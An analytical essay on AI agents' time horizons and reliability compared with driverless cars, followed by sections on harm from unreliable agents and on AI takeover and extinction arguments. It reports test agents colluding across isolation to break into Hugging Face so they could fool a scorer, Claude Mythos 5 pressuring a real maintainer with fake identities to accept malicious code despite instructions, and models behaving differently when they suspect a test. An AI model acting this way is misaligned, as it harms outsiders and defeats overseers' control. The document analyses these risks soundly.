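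Software improved much faster. In science questions, contest mathematics and programming, horizons of roughly one to three hours were doubling every two to six months. Tesla's doubled about every 20 months. METR's later figures are similar for software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported a doubling time of 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. A tenfold gain takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings:

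| System | Doubling time | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Software and reasoning benchmarks, 2025 | 2 to 6 months | 7 to 20 months |
| METR's checkable tasks, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 1 year |
| Tesla's driving, 2025 | About 20 months | 5.5 years |

If failures happen at a constant rate, a tenfold longer horizon means a tenth as many failures per hour of work, or one more nine of reliability. Software would then gain a nine every year, while Tesla's cars would take five and a half years to gain one. The best software horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and it doubled nearly five times in the 20 months that Tesla's cars would need for one doubling.

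The comparison has a serious weakness, which METR acknowledges. The driving data come from real roads, but all the software data come from benchmarks. Benchmark tasks are cheap to run and score, so developers can easily train models to do better on them. METR didn't know how much harder real tasks were, or whether AI was improving at them more slowly. The benchmarks also didn't test most of the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the US.

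Tesla is also an imperfect stand-in for driverless cars. Waymo was probably far ahead, but it did not publish the figures METR needed. Since 2017 it had claimed thousands of miles between interventions, without making clear what it counted as an intervention. Tesla drivers may use the software only where they expect it to work, which would lengthen the measured horizon. If they used newer versions on harder roads, the measurements would understate how fast the software improved.

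Results from computer-use benchmarks complicate the idea that weak perception explains the slow progress in driving. On these benchmarks, where an agent operates a computer through its screen or a web browser, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in programming and mathematics. On one of them, more than 75% of the failures its makers examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. Yet horizons on these benchmarks were roughly two years behind those in programming and mathematics and doubling about as fast. Inaccurate clicks made the agents worse at a given date but did not obviously slow their improvement.

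The doubling time seems more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in its figures for how long tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those figures could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

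Doublings may also vary in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This helps explain some of the early growth, but not the latest doublings, which occurred at horizons well above 30 minutes.

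### From half the time to 99%

Few people would hire a worker who failed at half of all tasks, so the horizon at higher success rates matters more for replacing people. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate it in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose a task consists of many steps, any of which could end the attempt, and longer tasks have more steps. If the chance of failure is the same for every minute of human working time, an agent's success rate halves each time the task gets longer by one 50% horizon, much as a radioactive sample decays. The longest task it can complete with probability p is:

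t = h × ln(1/p) / ln 2

Here h is the 50% horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. If h is 27 hours, or more than three working days, then t is 0.39 hours for a success rate of 99%. The agent could be that reliable only on tasks of 23 minutes or less.

Ord's constant-rate model predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found it to be only a quarter to a sixth as long in METR's original time-horizon data. Ord has since accepted, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the failure rate probably isn't constant. Agents seem to fail most often early in a task, so they do worse than the model predicts on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon and better on longer ones.

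Analyses summarised in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) used a more flexible formula:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, s sets the scale, and κ determines how the failure rate changes. If κ is 1, the rate is constant, and if κ is below 1, it declines as the task goes on. The best models had values between 0.6 and 0.9. For a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the different formulas give:

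| Success rate required | Constant failure rate | METR's rule for the odds | Declining failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 5.4 hours | 4.1 to 7.7 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 8 minutes | 1.4 to 15 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 33 seconds | 2 to 68 seconds |

The lower rows are extrapolations and deserve little trust. The same analyses put κ at about 0.37 for people. By that formula, a person with a 27-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks lasting about one second, which is absurd. Some of METR's human testers failed because they lacked the right expertise or didn't try hard, and the formula counts those failures as unreliability on all tasks. Most of the 99% estimates also fall in or near the 2-to-30-minute range, where Fithian found that task length hardly affects difficulty.

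METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does not give a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as those at lower rates, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. In the original data, the 50% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 80% horizon every 207 days.

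If that is right, the need for reliability causes only a short delay. Extending 99% reliability from 23 minutes to 27 hours takes about six doublings, or 22 months at METR's current rate. Starting from 1.4 minutes, the most pessimistic estimate in the table, it takes about ten doublings, or three years. At the rate METR found for Tesla's cars, the same improvements would take 10 and 17 years. So the delay depends much more on how fast agents improve than on which formula is right.

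### Why a success rate of 50% can mean different things

A declining failure rate has two possible explanations. An agent might become less likely to fail once it has understood the task and completed the first steps, or the rate might be constant for each task but differ between tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy for the agent and half are hard. The agent fails most of the hard ones early, so after an hour most of the attempts still running are on easy tasks. The average failure rate then falls even though the rate for each task stays the same.

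*Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that time-horizon data cannot separate these explanations, because the data compare different tasks. Running the same task repeatedly can help. METR did this with OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks close to the model's time horizon of about two and a quarter hours. The model always succeeded at about a third of the tasks, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A good deal of its unreliability therefore came from tasks it couldn't do at all.

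*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) offers some support for a constant failure rate within one kind of task. It tested agents on artificial tasks of adjustable length, in 10,664 recorded runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success fell by about the same proportion with each added step. In the other eight, strong models were nearly perfect up to a certain length and then suddenly began to fail. The study did not test for a gradually declining failure rate, so it can't rule one out. The sudden failures show that short trials alone can be a poor guide to how an agent will do on longer tasks, just as a perfect ten-mile drive is little evidence of how a car will do over the next million miles.

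If tasks differ this much, there may be no length below which an agent does every task reliably. It could reliably do some jobs that take a person a week but usually fail at others that take five minutes. A company could then use it only for the jobs it does well, as a robotaxi company restricts its cars to certain streets and weather.

### Whether software needs as many nines

Andrej Karpathy, who compared his work on Tesla's software to a march of nines, thinks production software needs the same process. In his October 2025 interview he accepted that mistakes in many jobs do less harm than mistakes in driving, but he did not include programming among those jobs. One error in code that millions of people use can open a security hole and expose their personal data. On this view, an agent that writes a working program in a demonstration is at the same stage as the car that once gave him a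 perfect ride.

The usual reply is that people can test software before they rely on it, ask it to try again if it fails, and undo changes that cause trouble. A car can't retry an emergency stop. Paul Christiano similarly argued that the need for reliability will slow the automation of most jobs less than it slowed the automation of driving.

How much a second attempt helps depends on why the first one failed. If an agent has an independent 50% chance at every attempt and a test always recognises a correct answer, three attempts succeed 87.5% of the time and seven succeed 99% of the time. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest much smaller gains. Suppose the agent always succeeds at a third of the tasks, never succeeds at a third, and has a 50% chance per attempt at the rest. One attempt still succeeds half the time:

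1/3 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 50%

But three attempts raise this to only 62.5%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 67%. Retrying helps when the agent slips occasionally, but not when it lacks the ability to do the task.

Testing has a different weakness, because someone has to know what a correct answer looks like. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, and warned that progress in other work might not have sped up as much. METR's tasks are also skewed toward work that computers can check. An early version of its data included some messier tasks, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model exceeded a 30% success rate on the messier half. METR has also found that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when a program runs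 automatic tests, since a maintainer might reject code that passes every test.

In November 2026 METR added tasks that require more judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, was not surprised that they fell short on open-ended work. But *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, when every model had been clearly below the bar a year earlier. METR has too few tasks of this kind for anyone to calculate a doubling time for judgment yet.

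Companies can undo mistakes in many kinds of software. They can restore yesterday's version of a website in minutes, but they can't make thieves return stolen data, and they can undo a mistake only after someone notices it. Karpathy's comparison with driving is therefore strongest for code that handles security, money or medical records, and weak for an analysis that a colleague reads before anyone acts on it.

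### Agents at work in late 2026

Some of the best evidence on how agents perform outside benchmarks comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). It estimated that in October, OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The October figure suggests a 50% horizon of a little under three hours in real research, about a tenth of the 27 hours METR found on checkable tasks. At the rate of improvement METR found, a tenfold gap equals about one year of progress.

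The two percentages also give a rough estimate of how fast agents are improving at real work. If METR's rule for the odds applies, going from 23% to 46% at the same task length in seven months equals about 1.7 doublings, or one every four months. If failures instead happen at a constant rate, it equals about 0.9 doublings, or one every seven to eight months. Both rates are far faster than Tesla's one doubling every 20 months, though two percentages from one company are weak evidence for a trend.

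OpenAI's researchers also choose what to delegate, and their choices may have changed during those months. In September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks. The percentages would understate the improvement if tasks of a given length had become harder, and overstate it if researchers had become better at recognising what agents can do.

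Average success rates also hide large differences between jobs. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks in inference coding, which is writing the software that runs finished models for users. Long tasks often still need a person. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI found that more than half of the tasks its agents completed successfully over four to eight hours had required at least one human intervention. Similarly, a Waymo car may stop for advice and then finish its trip. In both cases human help makes the system look more independent than it is, but the person's time may be a small part of the cost.

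The gap between benchmarks and real work is wider at higher success rates. Ramez Naam estimated the 80% horizon in real work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's agents and 9 minutes for Google's, according to Faisal. OpenAI's 80% horizon is roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon, compared with a quarter to a sixth in METR's original data. If these estimates are right, agents in real work still fail at many short tasks, which looks a lot like the long tail that delayed driverless cars.

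Some of those failures may not reflect the agents' ability, because a few of the tasks may be impossible as described. Naam discusses this objection in an addendum. Impossible tasks matter more when the required success rate is higher. If 10% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and no agent could reach 99%. A fair comparison would require data on how often a skilled person completes the same tasks.

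Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any of the tasks, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% when graded by hand against the employee standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

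Hong's trial also bears on whether AI could do the checking. The models tended to rely on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. A model with that preference would check its own work poorly. A second model might help, but less if both make the same mistakes.

Software agents do seem to have a last mile, and their results in real work are well below their results on benchmarks. But the best available estimates put their rate of improvement at several times Tesla's, so although the history of driverless cars is a good reason to expect a gap, it is a poor guide to how many years the gap will last. The main uncertainty is whether success at high reliability and on work that is hard to check will improve as fast as success on METR's tasks. Naam's evidence of slower progress in real work is discouraging about high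 reliability.

### How quickly organisations use what works

A robotaxi company has to buy each car it adds and prepare for each new city. A software company can give a better agent to every customer on the same day because copying a program costs almost nothing, though running it costs more. In October the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reported bills of up to $23,000 a day. At $2,400 a day, 250 working days would cost $600,000 per person, or $600 billion a year for a million workers. OpenAI's own costs are presumably below its list prices, and prices for a given level of ability may fall, but few employers could afford to use agents as heavily as OpenAI does today.

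Organisations also have to change how they work. Rodney Brooks expects software to take 20 years or more to spread at scale. Within a few years of ChatGPT's release, 84% of software developers in a Stack Overflow survey used AI tools or planned to, which is far quicker than Brooks expects if adoption means trying a tool. But only 29% trusted the tools, and the most common complaint was about answers that were almost right. Developers who distrust the output have to check it, so they may save little time and have less reason to reorganise their work around it.

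Programmers are also likely to adopt such tools early. They can install one without asking many people, and their work comes with tests. A hospital that adopts one has to protect patients' records, decide who is responsible for errors and train staff who have little free time. High use among programmers is therefore weak evidence against Brooks's forecast for the rest of the economy. His forecast may well prove right for hospitals and government offices.

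Coding agents have spread quickly inside OpenAI. By September 2026 researchers were using them throughout the day, often several at once. Fortune reported that in mid-August researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, and that several teams had stopped holding office hours for technical problems because agents handled much of that work. It also reported that a few users seemed comfortable with many agents, while most used them more sparingly and hesitantly. People still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

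An AI company can use agents to build better ones even if other organisations adopt them slowly. A company that develops agents knows their weaknesses, has plenty of computing power, and can use a new version internally before selling it. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Slow adoption elsewhere could still hold back AI research, because AI companies need customers to help pay for the computers that run their experiments.

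## Harm by agents that are not reliable

An agent that fails at half its tasks needs close supervision at work, but it can still be dangerous. The argument from driverless cars rules this out only if causing harm takes as much reliability as driving a taxi. Robotaxis have to be very reliable because the public judges the company by its worst moments, and Cruise never recovered from one badly handled crash. Some kinds of harm are possible even with frequent failure, as when a burglar tries a hundred locked doors and gets in through the only one that opens.

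### Many attempts, one success

If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attacker who makes 1,200 independent attempts, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, has a 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%, chance of succeeding at least once. The same formula explains why robotaxis need to be so reliable, since a car with a one-in-a-thousand chance of crashing on each trip has a 70% chance of crashing at least once in 1,200 trips. An attacker might therefore be satisfied with a 0.1% success rate, even though a failure rate that high would ruin a taxi service.

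Under Ord's constant-rate formula, an agent with a 27-hour time horizon is 99% reliable only on tasks that would take a skilled person up to 23 minutes, but it also has a 1% chance of completing a task that would take that person about 180 hours. Both figures are extrapolations. The 180-hour figure matters for an attack that the agent can repeat, while the 23-minute figure matters for a taxi, which has to be reliable on every trip.

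The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how well they can hack simulated computer networks. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that a preview version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed one simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a harder one, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. A 30% success rate would be too low for most jobs, but five independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once 83% of the time.

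### Alarms, shared obstacles and shared discoveries

Real attempts are rarely independent, and defenders do not usually stand by while an attacker makes 1,200 of them. Suppose each attempt has a chance p of succeeding and a chance d of instead setting off an alarm that ends the whole campaign. However long the campaign could otherwise last, the chance of success cannot exceed p / (p + d). For 1,200 attempts with a one-in-a-thousand chance each:

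| Chance that an attempt sets off the alarm | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| 0.1% | 45% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 1% |

An alarm that misses 99 attempts in 100 can therefore still remove most of the danger, as long as someone acts on it immediately. If another 100 attempts go ahead before anyone responds, the 9% in the table rises to about 18%.

Attempts can also fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the target has a flaw the agents can exploit, which would give each attempt a 1% chance of success, and a 90% chance that it has no such flaw. The average chance per attempt is still one in a thousand, but the chance that any of 1,200 attempts succeeds is now only about 10%. If the flaw exists, about 12 would succeed on average. A shared cause makes it less likely that any attempt succeeds but increases the damage when one does, much as a power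 cut strands many robotaxis at once.

Agents that share what they learn do better than independent ones. Suppose an attack has three steps, and an agent has a 10% chance of working out each one. An agent working alone has a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing all three, so the chance that at least one of 1,200 such agents succeeds is 70%. Now suppose that 90 agents cooperate, with 30 working on each step and passing on whatever they find. The chance that at least one of the 30 works out a given step is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%, and the chance of completing all three steps is 88%.

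### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged in under a week. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as set. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could pass anyway.

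The intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to the police. Its monitoring, which uses AI to sort through warnings, had detected the intrusion. When the company announced the attack on 16 July, it still did not know which model was responsible.

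The number of agents happens to match the 1,200 in the worked example, but these agents were far from independent. About 95% ran on the same research model, and the agents pooled their findings. When one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face and another reproduced it, hundreds dropped other work to build on the discovery. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, so a failed attempt by one could still help the others.

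Some of the agents' joint projects broke down in conflict. The agents broke into Hugging Face looking for something that would help them fool the scorer, but they found little of use. Their activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, partly for this reason and partly because many of their runs had ended.

Wijk and colleagues had to rely heavily on AI, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the records. They warn that it made errors and might have presented the agents' conduct too charitably. OpenAI also limited the period and the questions they could investigate. These limits affect the account of motives more than the basic facts, since Hugging Face had independently reported an intrusion by a swarm of AI agents.

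The attack is also evidence against the premise in *AI as Normal Technology* that risks come mainly from deploying AI, because OpenAI had not intended to release the research model as a product.

### Claude Mythos 5 and a software maintainer

The other incident became known later that month. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs.

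In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented the agents from succeeding.

Human vigilance also has to be very reliable, because even a low failure rate matters over many attempts. If maintainers reject 99% of malicious changes, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts gets through. In this incident, the agents' unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but security staff didn't notice unusual traffic until 28 July. They then stopped every run within an hour.

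Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the model. They replayed the run in a simulation from just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still attacked in every replay they observed. When asked separately, it often answered that the attack would harm a real person.

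They then added an explicit instruction not to attack, and the model attacked in 3 of 25 replays. They put the instruction in the model's summary, and it might have worked better in the original task. But a safeguard that fails 12% of the time has about a 92% chance of failing at least once in 20 independent runs. Unreliability at staying within limits makes agents more dangerous, but the sceptics' argument covers only unreliability at completing tasks.

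At least one model besides Mythos 5 attacked in these replays, but Claude Opus 5.5 did not. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because Opus 5.5 more often recognised that it might be in a test. If so, its better record is weaker evidence of how it would behave outside tests.

The incidents also bear on the dispute about AI's goals. In both incidents, the agents were trying to pass tests, and they harmed or tried to harm outsiders because it seemed useful for the task. This is consistent with the sceptics' view that few goals would require killing everyone, but it shows that agents may be willing to do harm even when harm is not their goal. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) names the same willingness to do harm for a narrow task as one cause of the AISI incident and of three earlier break-ins by Anthropic's models.

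### How much two test incidents can prove

Neither incident required a robot. The agents made a company rebuild its computers and pressured a stranger through fake accounts, and people did any physical work that followed. One of the Hugging Face investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called that attack "a major warning shot".

But neither incident caused mass harm, and reading private datasets is very far from killing large numbers of people. Both incidents came from tests that encouraged hacking, with some of the models' usual safeguards switched off. AISI had also deliberately given its agents internet access. In August, AISI reported no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

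Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million records of its models' work, mostly from testing and training. The search, which did not cover AISI's test, found four break-ins to outside systems and no other cases as serious. Four in 481 million is not a meaningful failure rate, because most of those runs probably gave the model no way to reach the internet. All four break-ins happened in exercises built by one outside partner, where a mistake gave the models internet access while they were told they were in a simulation. They are therefore closer to one failure than to four separate ones, and fixing the shared mistake should prevent more like them.

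### What killing everyone would require

A sceptic can accept all this and still argue that causing human extinction is a different kind of task from a break-in. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report from the RAND Corporation, examined whether AI could kill everyone. RAND researchers had earlier calculated how many miles it takes to prove a car safe. Michael Vermeer, the report's lead author, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war worried him more than "AI doom".

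The report considered three ways in which AI might contribute to extinction: nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate interference with the climate. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* summarises its overall conclusion as possible but extremely difficult. The routes differ in how much they would demand of an AI system:

- **Nuclear war** is an unlikely route to extinction. An AI system would need access to the weapons or influence over the people who control them, and people far from the targets could survive even a very large war.
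- **Climate change** is also an unlikely route. Deliberately altering the climate enough to threaten everyone would take industry on a scale that is hard to build or hide without human help.
- **Pandemics** are a bigger threat. A disease can spread without further work by whoever released it, but isolated groups might escape it and governments would have time to respond.

RAND's conclusions do not show that AI is safe more broadly. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that AI could still cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to do so, connected it to critical systems and let it make decisions.

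Killing everyone would also require a success rate with many nines. A disaster that killed 99.9% of eight billion people would leave eight million survivors, and one that killed 99.99% would leave 800,000. Even if fewer than 10,000 scattered survivors could not recover, an attacker would need almost six nines to get below that number. The attacker loses the advantage of needing only one success, because the attack fails if any group survives and recovers.

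An AI system would also have to keep running throughout the catastrophe. Its computers depend on people to operate power stations, cooling systems and chip factories, and to supply spare parts. If the electricity failed halfway through, the AI would stop working while many people were still alive. Replacing those workers would take capable robots that nobody has built yet. An AI system with long-term goals would therefore have a reason to keep people alive, at least until it could do without them. This is the sceptics' strongest remaining argument, and it holds even if AI reasons well and improves quickly. This dependence on people offers less protection against a system that does not plan for its own survival, though such a system would find it harder to kill everyone.

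### Acting through people

The Existential Risk Observatory posted a reply to RAND on the forum LessWrong. The main counter-argument in the discussion there was that an AI system would take control of society first and could then get people to do the physical work, perhaps without telling them its purpose. Past genocides show that those who control a population can turn some of its members against the rest, even with simple technology. Once people had permanently lost control, the AI would have no need to hurry, so it could wait for robots or have people build them.

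A good reply to the claim that AI needs robots before it can do serious harm is that people already follow instructions from managers they have never met, and computers already run much of the machinery people depend on. The physical requirements for causing extinction would then delay it but not rule it out.

The reply still depends on the assumption that an AI could take control and keep it, which is the hardest part. Breaking into one company takes a single success, but holding power over a society means preventing every effective revolt for years. Secrecy also requires repeated success. If an AI system had a 99.9% chance each day of hiding its plans from everyone who could stop it, its chance of hiding them for three years would be only about 33%. People can also refuse, as the software maintainer did. So the lesson from driverless cars applies to takeover, though less strongly if people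 have already handed over so much authority that the AI no longer needs to hide.

A takeover that left people alive and prosperous but permanently powerless would not count as an existential catastrophe under the strict definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. Someone who considers such a future almost as bad as extinction should find the physical obstacles less reassuring, because many of them help keep people alive but not in control.

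### Which dangers friction slows

Last-mile friction has several sources, and each limits a different kind of harm. Unreliability slows harm that requires AI to succeed every time. Slow adoption limits harm that requires AI to be in many workplaces, and robots' poor dexterity limits harm that requires physical work without human help.

| Danger | What it requires | How much friction slows it |
|---|---|---|
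| Break-ins and theft of data | One success among many attempts | Little |
| Tricking people into helping | One person who agrees before another raises the alarm | Little |
| Sabotage inside an AI company | A few copies of a capable system | Little |
| A secret campaign lasting years | No serious slip on any day | A lot, while agents remain unreliable |
| Lasting control of a society | Wide adoption or human obedience, and few mistakes | A lot, but less as people delegate more |
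| An economy that runs without people | Millions of dependable robots | Most of all |

These are judgments about AI in late 2026, and some could change quickly. For example, better agents would make a long secret campaign easier even without progress in robotics. An attack in the upper half of the table could also help with one in the lower half, if stolen money or credentials gave an AI system access to people and machines it could not otherwise use.

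Engineered disease, the route that worried RAND most, does not fit neatly into any row. Laboratory work requires manual skill, which AI lacks but a person who wanted to cause a pandemic could supply. In that case, slow progress in robotics gives little protection. Protection has to come from the difficulty of the laboratory work, controls on who can obtain dangerous materials, and safeguards that stop AI from helping.
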